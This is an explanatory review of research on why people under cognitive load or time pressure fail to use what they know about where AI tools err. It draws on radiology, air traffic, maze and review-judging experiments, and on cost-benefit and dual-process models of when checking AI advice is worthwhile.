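# How Cognitive Load and Time Pressure Stop People Using What They Know About AI Errors

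## What a user must do to act on a known AI weakness

Error knowledge is what a user correctly believes about where and how often an AI system errs. Much of the case for human oversight of AI depends on it. A doctor or an air traffic controller who knows a tool's weak spots can, in principle, double-check its advice where it tends to fail and accept it elsewhere. Yet people with this knowledge still follow bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice, and a heavy workload or a close deadline is the obvious explanation to test. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied such lapses since at least the early 1990s, at first mostly in aviation and now increasingly with AI.

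Suppose a radiologist works with an AI tool that marks collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The radiologist has learned that the tool often misses small collapses when the patient is lying down. X-rays taken in that position are a failure region, a recognisable kind of case in which an AI is wrong more often than usual. Late in a shift, with dozens of scans unread and a surgeon waiting on the phone, the radiologist opens an X-ray of a patient who was lying down, and the tool marks it as clear.

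To act on a known weakness, the radiologist has to remember it, see that it applies to this X-ray, decide to check, carry out the check, and then overrule the tool or accept its answer. Remembering and recognising the weakness take a second or two, but they need attention, because nothing on the screen brings it to mind and the radiologist is thinking about the surgeon. Deciding to check means weighing the time and effort involved against the harm a mistake would do. The check itself takes time, perhaps several minutes with older scans open alongside, and needs attention throughout. Overruling the tool is quick, but a radiologist who has only had a hurried look will have little evidence against its answer.

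A competing task and a deadline should therefore interfere at different steps. A distracted radiologist may never think of the AI's weakness, while a hurried one may think of it but skip the check. Dual-process theories explain the skipped check by dividing thinking into fast, low-effort processes and slow, effortful ones that can correct them. Most experiments record only the final answer, so when someone accepts wrong advice, researchers can rarely tell which step failed. For medical imaging, *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) lists overload from several tasks, complexity and fatigue among the conditions that make such lapses worse, though its typical examples come from aviation.

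### Terms and measures

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, as when the radiologist signs off the X-ray as clear but the lung has collapsed. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right, as when a radiologist fed up with the tool stops looking at its marks. Work on automation also distinguishes commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from an automated system, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the collapsed lung. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper that developed a questionnaire on the subject, defines an omission error as a failure to act on an accurate signal, which is closer to underreliance. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its known reliability warrants.

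Researchers need to measure overreliance and underreliance separately, because people who avoid one may be prone to the other. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered performance from 0.512 to 0.340 among nonexperts in an art task, and from 0.510 to 0.439 among professionals in a dermatology task (1 would be perfect). The nonexperts who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 trials where the AI was correct, with a correlation of about −0.42. These measures don't account for what participants knew about the AI's errors.

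Where the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting the advice in full. A pathologist who first puts the share of tumour cells in a sample at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, which gives a weight of 0.5. Users must commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The weight cannot be calculated when the two answers match, so researchers drop those cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a mean weight across 28 participants of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The comparison did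 not take account of what participants knew about the AI's errors. A higher weight is an improvement when the advice is good, so the figure alone cannot establish overreliance.

Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory at a given moment. The AI itself can add to that demand. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses the term "cognitive burden" only for the recurring effort of reconciling AI advice with one's own view, which builds up over repeated use. Time pressure is having, or feeling that one has, less time than a task normally takes.

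An experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how researchers produce both cognitive load and time pressure. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, had people reroute aircraft around storms while also doing two side tasks, reporting crowded sectors of airspace and sorting incoming messages. Each side task required four responses in low-load rounds and ten in high-load rounds. To create time pressure, the experimenters gave participants four minutes to reroute five aircraft and deducted 500 points for overrunning, plus 10 more for every ten seconds over. They also made checking slower by showing a route's details only three seconds after a participant asked for them.

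Participants then rated on a ten-point scale how demanding each round had felt. Ratings of mental demand rose from 5.1 under low load to 6.5 under high load, and ratings of time pressure rose from 4.6 to 6.5, although the limit was four minutes in both conditions. Extra tasks leave less time for the main one, so an experiment designed to vary only load can easily vary time pressure too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused the harm.

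### Using error knowledge with attention to spare

To judge the effect of load, we first need to know how well people use knowledge of AI errors without it. The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. It had 132 online participants sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, boat and oven. On 192 of the trials, an AI classifier's suggestions appeared beside the picture, in a darker green the more confident the classifier was. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, which were worse than people at the task, about as good, or better. Participants weren't told where the classifier failed, but they saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could find out. The experiment had no deadline and no side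 task.

Participants were more accurate with the AI than without it at all three levels, even when the classifier was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy also came close to a ceiling that the researchers computed by counting a picture as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. Even when participants had little confidence in their answers, they were far more accurate than if they had always copied the classifier. The result is clearest for the weak classifier. With the other two, participants scored close to the classifier's own accuracy, so they could have got much the same score by mostly agreeing with it.

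Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that feedback helped people learn what the AI could do well. They offer two other possible reasons: people are expert at recognising everyday objects, and having to state their confidence made them think carefully. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from the other two. The green shading probably helped too, because it showed which suggestions were doubtful as participants saw them, so they had less to remember.

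Feedback may help people less when they are busy. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) raises the possibility that operators under high workload stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier impression of it. The experiment did not test this conjecture, and its participants had only one task, classifying vessels.

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes takes less work than giving them feedback on every case, but it has worked less consistently. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells dominated a tissue sample. The simulated AI gave 60 recommendations and got ten wrong, always on samples with the same narrow 60-to-40 majority of one colour. These samples formed a clearly defined failure region, but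 no participant learned of it in advance. At most, participants read how often this AI erred, or that AI systems in general can err. The experimenters then switched the AI off and had participants judge 25 more samples alone. The table gives the share of failure-region samples that each group misjudged. The ranges for the second experiment cover two versions, in which the AI either raised false alarms or missed the disease.

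| Experiment | What participants read about AI errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| 2 | Nothing | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
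| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message worked better than no information, though the difference was statistically reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "80% correct" message, which conveys the same fact, did not reliably help. The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. The error rate there was still 32%, compared with 4% among people who worked alone and found the task easy.

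This experiment gives only weak evidence that the warning still protected later judgements, once the AI was off. Vicente and Matute argue that it did, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other at that stage either.

Participants made these mistakes despite having a fair idea of how often the AI failed. More than four in five participants in both AI groups of the third experiment reported noticing errors, and they put the AI's error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true figure of 17%. Many either had not worked out where it failed or did not use what they had worked out. A warning about where the AI failed might have helped more, but none of the three experiments included one.

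An older experiment did tell people where an aid was less reliable. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had air traffic controllers use an aid to look for aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Controllers who knew this beforehand appropriately trusted the aid less in those scenarios, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more conflicts, both real and false. They were also generally more willing to accept the aid's judgements without question, which was usually the right thing to do.

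### Testing error knowledge under load

An experimenter who wants to test whether load stops people using error knowledge has to vary both the load and the knowledge. Some participants learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong and others do not, and each group works with and without extra load. If load blocks the knowledge, taught participants should resist wrong advice better than untaught ones when there is no extra load, and lose much of that advantage when there is.

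The FAA rerouting study is the only experiment of this design. The experimenters chose beforehand which routes the aid would recommend, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test with a modern AI model. The participants were sixteen FAA staff who had never managed traffic flow. Eight learned that the aid ran on one of two algorithms, each reliable for flights in one direction and unreliable for flights in the other. The remaining eight heard only that the aid's reliability would vary from round to round.

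The two groups performed equally well under low load, but the taught group scored higher under high load (p = .010). This is the opposite of what one would expect if load kept people from using what they know. Woroch and colleagues explain that participants who had time could compare the routes themselves, so knowing when to trust the aid helped only when they could not. The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Taught participants reported relying on the aid more when it was reliable, while untaught participants reported relying on it about equally whether or not it was reliable.

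However, the design made the knowledge unusually easy to use. Taught participants had the rule on a printed reference card. They saw the algorithm and the flight direction before each round began, and the aid's reliability then stayed the same for all five aircraft. This meant they could recall the rule and recognise whether it applied just once per round, before the clock started. The radiologist has no card and gets no such pause. The taught group's advantage under load also did not depend detectably on whether the aid was reliable in that round, so some of it may have come from accepting good advice faster.

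A follow-up weakens the finding further. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, tested eight more novices on the same task to compare two styles of basic instruction. None of the eight learned the rule about reliability. The researchers expected them to do worse than the original untaught group because their instruction was only a slideshow, but they scored higher under high load. Woroch and Zingale allow that the new group may have been better at the task. The original untaught group, which is the comparison group in both experiments, may also have been unusually poor under load. The groups did not differ in rounds without the aid in either experiment, so that check does not remove the doubt about the 2017 result. With only eight people in each group, that result deserves little weight until someone replicates it.

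Driving research offers a less direct comparison. DeGuzman (2023) trained people either on the limitations of driver-assistance systems or on the driver's responsibility for the car, then put them in a simulator with a secondary task and a monitor that reminded them to watch the road. Responsibility training led to fewer long glances at the secondary task and earlier takeovers when a conflict was developing. Training on limitations brought no such benefit. The journal article *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports the same contrast, with added benefits for events that the training covered. Because these results compare kinds of training, they cannot isolate the effect of load, but they suggest that teaching people where automation fails may not be enough to make them watch for the failure.

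A test closer to the radiologist's position would drop the reference card, mix cases from inside and outside the failure region, and have participants describe the region at the end. Someone who can describe it but followed the AI's wrong advice inside it probably remembered the weakness but failed at a later step. The cases outside the region would show whether busy participants also start rejecting good advice.

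In August 2026, Cao (2026) registered a trial on part of this topic, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*. Cao plans to have about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States, each solve eight reasoning and decision problems with an AI recommendation for each. The problems are easy or difficult, the recommendations are right or wrong, and the main outcome is whether the person answers correctly. The trial runs until the end of February 2027, and its registry entry listed no results in September 2026.

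*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that they often leave out problem difficulty, so it is worth studying in its own right. But difficulty is an imperfect stand-in for load. A harder problem makes a person's own answer less trustworthy, which can make relying on the AI sensible, whereas a ringing phone adds load without making the problem harder. The public description of Cao's trial also doesn't mention teaching participants where the AI fails. Its results should therefore be evidence on whether wrong advice does more damage when problems are demanding, and only indirectly on whether people under load fail to use what they know.

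## When checking the AI is worth the effort

A radiologist who remembers the AI tool's weakness may still decide not to check its answer, and sometimes that is sensible. A check takes time, the tool is usually right, and the check can miss the error anyway. Checking a piece of advice is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the advice is wrong in this kind of case, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the time and effort needed to find out whether the advice is right. A user who knows about the AI's errors uses a different q for different kinds of cases.

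Suppose an uncaught error means 30 minutes of repair work for the user the next day. A check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors. The AI is wrong in 25% of cases inside its failure region and 3% of cases outside it. Inside the region, a check saves an average of 0.25 × 0.8 × 30 = 6 minutes of repair work, more than the 4 minutes it takes. Outside the region, it saves only 0.72 minutes. The user should therefore check inside the region and accept the AI's advice everywhere else.

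If a deadline makes each minute today worth two minutes tomorrow, the 4-minute check counts as 8 minutes, but the repair still counts as 30 because it comes after the deadline. A check inside the failure region still saves only 6 minutes, so the user stops checking. Their beliefs haven't changed, and they could still describe the region if asked. A hurried check may also catch fewer errors. If d fell to 0.5, a check inside the region would save 3.75 minutes, which is less than even the original 4 minutes.

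A distracted user can skip the same checks because they don't notice which cases fall inside the failure region. If one case in ten does, the AI is wrong in about 5% of cases overall. The user has only this average to go on, so a check seems to save just 1.2 minutes. A reminder on the screen would help this user but not the hurried one, who already remembers where the AI fails.

The rule leaves out the harm checks do when they lead people to overrule good advice. If the user wrongly rejects 5% of right answers after checking, and each of these mistakes also wastes 30 minutes, a check outside the failure region would lose about 1.5 minutes on average and save 0.72. It would therefore do harm even if it took no time. Inside the region, a check would still be worth making, but only just. The rule also applies to each check separately, whereas someone with a fixed amount of checking time per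 day has to rank cases.

### Choosing how closely to look

People can choose how thoroughly to check the AI. For example, they can glance at an X-ray or study it for ten minutes. Economists model this choice with a theory called rational inattention, in which people take in information until more wouldn't be worth the effort. Information is measured by how much it reduces the person's uncertainty, and the effort each unit takes is called λ (lambda). Someone who is tired, busy or short of time has a higher λ.

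Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use this theory to study how input from a machine changes human decisions. In the simplest case, a person chooses between two actions and receives a payoff of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. If μ is the chance, before looking, that a particular action is right, then Boyacı and colleagues show that the person will take it with probability

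p = μ / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − μ) / (e^(1/λ) − 1)

as long as this comes to between 0 and 1. When it comes to 1 or more, the person takes the action without looking at all, and when it comes to 0 or less, they rule it out without looking.

This formula can illustrate when a user would accept an AI's advice without checking it, though Boyacı and colleagues do not apply it that way. If μ is the chance that the advice is right, the user accepts it without checking when μ is above 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)) and rejects it without checking when μ is below 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). The table applies these thresholds to the earlier example, in which the AI's advice is right 75% of the time inside the failure region and 97% outside it.

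| Cost of information (λ) | Accepts unexamined above | Rejects unexamined below | Wrong advice accepted inside the region | Wrong advice accepted outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 5% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 39% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 100% | 100% |

When checking takes the least effort, the user examines all advice to some extent but looks much harder inside the failure region. When it takes a middling amount of effort, they check only inside the region, and not closely enough to catch every error. When it takes the most effort, they accept everything. The user has the same accurate beliefs about the AI in every row, so an observer who saw only the bottom row could easily conclude that the user had never heard of the failure region. The thresholds for rejection matter less for advice that is usually right, but they apply to warnings that are usually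 false, such as many alarms.

Boyacı and colleagues analyse a different situation, in which the machine provides information that is always accurate but sometimes incomplete. The person receives this information without effort but has to find out the rest. They prove that the machine's input always improves the overall accuracy of decisions, although it can make some kinds of error, such as false positives, more common.

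They also show that highly accurate machine input can make people work harder when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. The thresholds in the table help to explain why. At λ = 1, a doctor who sees a 15% chance of a condition will rule it out without looking further, because 15% is below the 26.9% threshold. If a machine's result then raises the chance to 40%, a closer look becomes worthwhile. The doctor will make better decisions on average but will have more work. In a summary of the paper, ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where Boyacı and de Véricourt work, warns that adding a machine can be counterproductive for such reasons.

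An organisation that introduces AI to relieve overloaded staff could therefore add to their load. But this is a mathematical result about an idealised decision-maker, and the machine in the model is always accurate, so the result does not directly apply to how often busy people follow wrong advice.

### Experiments on the effort of checking

If people weigh up effort in this way, making checks easier should reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). The AI was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone.

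Participants practised with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes, but nobody told them how accurate it was. The researchers also spread its errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. Since there was no pattern of errors to learn, the studies test whether people respond to the effort of checking, not whether they use what they know about where an AI tends to fail.

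In the first study, half the participants saw only the suggested exit, while the others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line. The highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes. It made no detectable difference in small mazes, where solving the puzzle is hardly more work than following the line, or in medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted one there.

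The second study gave the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which contains the same information but takes more effort to follow. People accepted more wrong answers with the written directions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation at all. A small exploratory study then made errors obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Checking this version took almost no effort, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. That is too few people to show that overreliance would always disappear.

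Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people valued explanations most when they saved the most work. Participants could solve a maze with just the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower reward after each choice to find the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

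The effect of maze size is harder to interpret. People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones, which Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute to the greater effort of solving the larger mazes. But some participants may have tried to solve the maze, got lost and settled for the AI's exit. Checking the AI's answer in a larger maze takes more effort and is also less likely to succeed, and participants' final answers don't show which of these led them to accept wrong suggestions.

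Most AI explanations are less helpful than a highlighted route. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare two AI systems that highlight text to explain their answers. The first is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source, which is all a reader needs to check the answer. The second classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words may well be what led the AI to its answer, but the reader has to read the whole review to discover that the answer is wrong.

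Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. People and AI together outperformed either alone in all five tests where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in none of the 21 where it didn't. In the other three, they outperformed either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The results divide this cleanly partly because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. One of the five successes is the maze research, so the table doesn't independently support that research.

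Fok and Weld also point out that a check may show that an AI is wrong without showing the right answer. If the AI's route goes through a wall, the person knows it is invalid but still has to find a correct one. Disagreeing with an AI is therefore often more work than agreeing with it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the extra work of correcting an AI's errors affected 2,784 online participants. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether an AI had read a figure correctly, though the researchers had in fact prepared the AI's answers. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. The tutorial explained the rules for reading the tables but not where the AI tended to fail.

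The results come from the last seven tables, in which the AI was wrong four times. People who had to enter a correct figure marked fewer of the AI's figures as wrong. They missed more errors, as the cost-benefit account predicts, but they also rejected fewer figures that were right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw data, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues accounted for participants' characteristics and other factors.

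Having to enter a number makes an error more tiresome to report but no harder to find. People seem to have wanted stronger evidence before disagreeing with the AI, which reduced both good and bad corrections. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. For a radiologist whose tool misses collapsed lungs, accepting a wrong "clear" is usually far worse than an unnecessary second look, so making it more work to disagree would do harm even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

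Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey on attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI also caught more errors and were more accurate. In the checking rule, they may have started with a higher q. Their scepticism suited this experiment because more than half of the AI's figures were wrong. With an AI that was wrong 3% of the time, the same attitude could easily have led to more wrong rejections than useful corrections.

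### Experiments on the stakes

People should also check more when they lose more from an error. In the fourth maze study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong AI answers when the bonus was higher. This is the best evidence from the maze research that overreliance is partly a choice, because the higher bonus didn't make the mazes any easier.

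Money, by contrast, made no meaningful difference in the emissions experiment, where Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The incentive was weak, worth less than 8 pence on average for ten tables. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best. The second explanation is plausible because a bonus can't help people who don't understand a rule, and participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

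In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used a stronger incentive. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants earned $0.50 for each correct answer, and in one condition they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. The AI was right on half the reviews. Participants did not know this, though they had seen it give one right and one wrong answer during practice.

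The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they did not become consistently better at telling good advice from bad. The rate at which people kept a right answer despite wrong advice fell by 6% among those who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who read one written by ChatGPT. When the words that had influenced the AI were highlighted, people facing a loss accepted good advice more often and resisted bad advice about as well as before. A 30-second limit, tested as a separate condition, harmed performance more consistently.

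The difficulty of the task explains much of this. People working alone identify fake reviews in this collection only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so d in the checking rule is close to zero. Reading such a review for longer takes time and reveals little. Participants also received no feedback after the practice round, so they could not tell whether their extra effort was helping. Incentives may work differently when combined with feedback.

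*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes could even backfire. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. They had practised on 20 other pictures, where they saw both the AI's suggestions and the correct diagnoses, so they knew it made mistakes, but nobody taught them which cases it got wrong. For some participants, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus was at risk. For the rest, it was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and they had to be more accurate to keep it.

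People in the high-stakes group took longer to decide when they had the AI's help, but they accepted more of its wrong advice and were no more accurate. Johnson suggests that they found it hard to confirm their own judgements and deferred to the AI under pressure. The experiment was small, though, and the two groups rated the task as equally important, so it is unclear how much the higher stakes changed their behaviour.

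These experiments suggest that higher stakes reduce overreliance mainly when people can reliably check the AI's answer. People can verify a route through a maze by tracing it, but rereading a hotel review seldom shows them whether the AI is right. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied both the stakes and how reliably people can check the answer in the same study.

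Some overreliance on AI can't be explained by people weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. In the third of Vicente and Matute's experiments on tissue samples, the AI led people into errors that those working alone rarely made, even though looking at the sample took almost no effort and would have been worth it.

### When accepting unchecked advice is reasonable

Researchers usually count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if checking would have been a waste of time. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it makes the quality of a decision depend on luck. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, they should follow the AI, and that is still the right decision when the AI turns out to be wrong.

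Fok and Weld prefer to judge people's strategy, meaning whether they rely on the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. People can base that expectation on what they know about the AI's errors. In Fok and Weld's example, experienced photographers leave a camera on automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The expectation can also depend on what the AI recommends. If a cautious tool rarely raises a false alarm, its user can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones.

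This standard is fairer to the user, but it compares only the AI's judgement with the person's own. The checking rule adds the option of verifying the AI's answer, which can be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate than the person using it, if the check is quick and catches most of the AI's errors. In the tool's failure region, the radiologist should open an older scan if it would settle the question in a minute, rather than ignore the tool just because it is weak there or accept its answer just because it is more accurate than an unaided glance.

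Skipping a check is a mistake when the user has the wrong values in mind. Someone who relies on the AI's average error rate will underestimate q inside the failure region, and someone who counts only their own trouble will underestimate L. Suppose an uncaught error loses the user 30 minutes but loses everyone affected the equivalent of 300 minutes in total. A check outside the failure region is then worth 7.2 minutes to the whole group and takes only 4, so it should go ahead. The user will skip it because they see a benefit of only 0.72 minutes. That decision is reasonable from the user's side, so teaching them more about the AI's errors would not change it.

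A user who never checks also won't notice when the AI changes. A software update might make the AI fail in new kinds of cases, and the user would keep their old estimate of q until an error caused visible harm. An occasional check can therefore be worth more than the benefit of catching a single error.

When an AI makes fewer errors, each check is worth less, which can lead users to stop checking and let more errors through. In the original example, the AI is wrong in 250 of every 1,000 cases inside its failure region. The user checks all of them and catches 80% of the errors, so 50 get through. If the developer then improves the AI until it is wrong in only 100 of those cases, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average but still takes 4, so the user sensibly stops checking. All 100 errors then get through, twice as many as before the improvement.

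Whether this is progress depends on who bears the loss from errors. If the user does, the total time falls from 5,500 minutes (4,000 to check 1,000 cases and 1,500 to repair the 50 missed errors) to 3,000 minutes to repair 100 errors without checking. If patients bear the loss, their share doubles from 1,500 minutes to 3,000, while the user saves the 4,000 minutes spent on checks.

At the error rate in Fok and Weld's example, one in 100,000, a four-minute check that catches 80% of errors saves time on average only if a mistake wastes more than 500,000 minutes, or about four years of full-time work. For most decisions, it would be right to accept the AI's advice unchecked. A few decisions, such as those where a mistake could kill someone, would still justify the check.

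## Dual-process accounts of falling back on the AI's answer

Vicente and Matute's third experiment showed that the effort of checking can't explain all overreliance. According to dual-process theories, people may also accept the AI's answer because it has already been supplied and they never start the effortful thinking needed to reject it.

The best-known dual-process theory is the default-interventionist model, and the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman each developed a version of it. In this model, fast, automatic processes produce a default answer, which slower thinking may or may not change. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define slower thinking by its heavy use of working memory, where people hold and manipulate a few pieces of information at a time. Slower thinking lets a person set aside what seems true and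 work through an alternative. Evans and Stanovich also reject the common simplifications that fast thinking is always to blame for errors and that a fast answer proves someone thought intuitively.

On this account, load and time pressure should mainly harm the slower thinking. A second task fills the working memory that slower thinking needs, and a deadline may end it before it produces anything, but the default answer is still available in both cases.

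Psychologists built the model for answers that come from a person's own mind, so applying it to AI means assuming that an answer on a screen can serve as the default. This is plausible because when the tool marks an X-ray as clear, the radiologist has a complete answer without having thought of one. But the radiologist may also have a first impression of the image, which can agree or conflict with the tool's answer.

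### What it takes to correct a default

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich writes that to correct a default, people must have the relevant knowledge ("mindware"), detect that it conflicts with the default, and override the default by holding it back while they find a better answer.

For the radiologist, the knowledge is that the tool is less reliable when patients are lying down. Detection means noticing that this X-ray shows such a patient, and the override means holding off on accepting the tool's "clear" result while comparing the X-ray with older scans.

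The surgeon's phone call mainly interferes with detection, while a deadline mainly interferes with the override, which takes the longest. But the phone call also weakens the override, because holding on to a doubt during a comparison uses working memory. A deadline can also impair detection, since a hurried radiologist may look at the image too briefly to notice the patient's position.

Detecting a conflict doesn't guarantee a correction, even when there is time. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a paper on advice from generative AI, distinguishes two responses to a conflict. People may hold back their first response and consider alternatives, or they may use effortful thinking to justify it, which the paper calls rationalisation. For example, a radiologist who slightly doubts an AI tool's answer could spend a minute thinking of reasons why the tool is probably right this time.

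In 2018, Stanovich arranged the possible failures along a scale of how well someone has learned the relevant knowledge. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, sets out the scale:

| How well the person has learned the knowledge | What happens when the default is wrong |
|---|---|
| Not at all | There is no conflict to detect |
| Slightly | The person could detect the conflict but doesn't |
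| Moderately | The person probably detects it, but the override is likely to fail |
| Well | The override is likely to succeed |
| So well that it is automatic | The right answer probably comes to mind at once |

If this is right, load should do little harm to people who have never heard of the tool's weakness, because they have no knowledge of it to use, or to people who recognise it automatically, because doing so takes little working memory. The people most at risk are those in between, such as a radiologist who read about the weakness in a training document last month.

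### Testing whether the quick answer comes first

Psychologists mostly test the model with reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. One example is the argument that penguins are birds because all birds lay eggs and penguins lay eggs. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since other animals lay eggs too. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias.

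Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) had people judge arguments of this sort either without a deadline or within ten seconds. The deadline substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct answers. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) lists this experiment among the traditional evidence for dual-process theories.

Load had a similar effect in another experiment. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys gave people a secondary task while they judged arguments. The task made them less accurate when the believable answer was illogical, but not when belief and logic supported the same answer. This is better evidence than a general drop in accuracy would be, because a distraction that simply made people careless should have reduced accuracy on both kinds of problem.

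Later results have been weaker. In 2009, Evans returned to the subject with Handley and Bacon in *Reasoning under time pressure*. They used a different form of argument, and less time did not increase belief bias. De Neys's 2023 review describes several null results in large replications and reports that effects in meta-analyses are very small, if they exist at all. In research on generosity, for example, manipulations that limited deliberation or encouraged intuition raised the share of generous choices by an average of 3.1%.

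Experiments of this kind also can't show whether any individual started with the wrong answer and then corrected it, because they compare people who had to hurry with people who didn't. The two-response method addresses this by having each person answer every problem twice. In Burič's study, participants had five or seven seconds to give their first answer, depending on the type of problem, and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time. The deadline and the memory task were meant to prevent effortful thinking. Participants then picked the pattern out of four options and answered the problem again with no time limit and nothing to remember.

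Many people who end up with the right answer give it the first time. If correct answers come from overriding a wrong default, these people should usually have started with a wrong answer.

### When the right answer is also quick

Drawing on such findings, De Neys criticizes dual-process theorists for tending to assume that only deliberation, not intuition, can produce some answers. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity and finds no solid evidence for it in research on logic, morality or generosity.

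In one of De Neys's examples, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has one red marble out of 10, and the large tray has nine out of 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people are drawn to the large one because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, people need to deliberate to realize that the small tray is better. On De Neys's view, someone used to thinking in proportions may sense this at once.

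Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, concede that older work exaggerated how often people override a default. But they deny that recent dual-process models of reasoning depend much on exclusivity. The automatic end of Stanovich's scale supports their view, since it allows for people whose first answer is correct.

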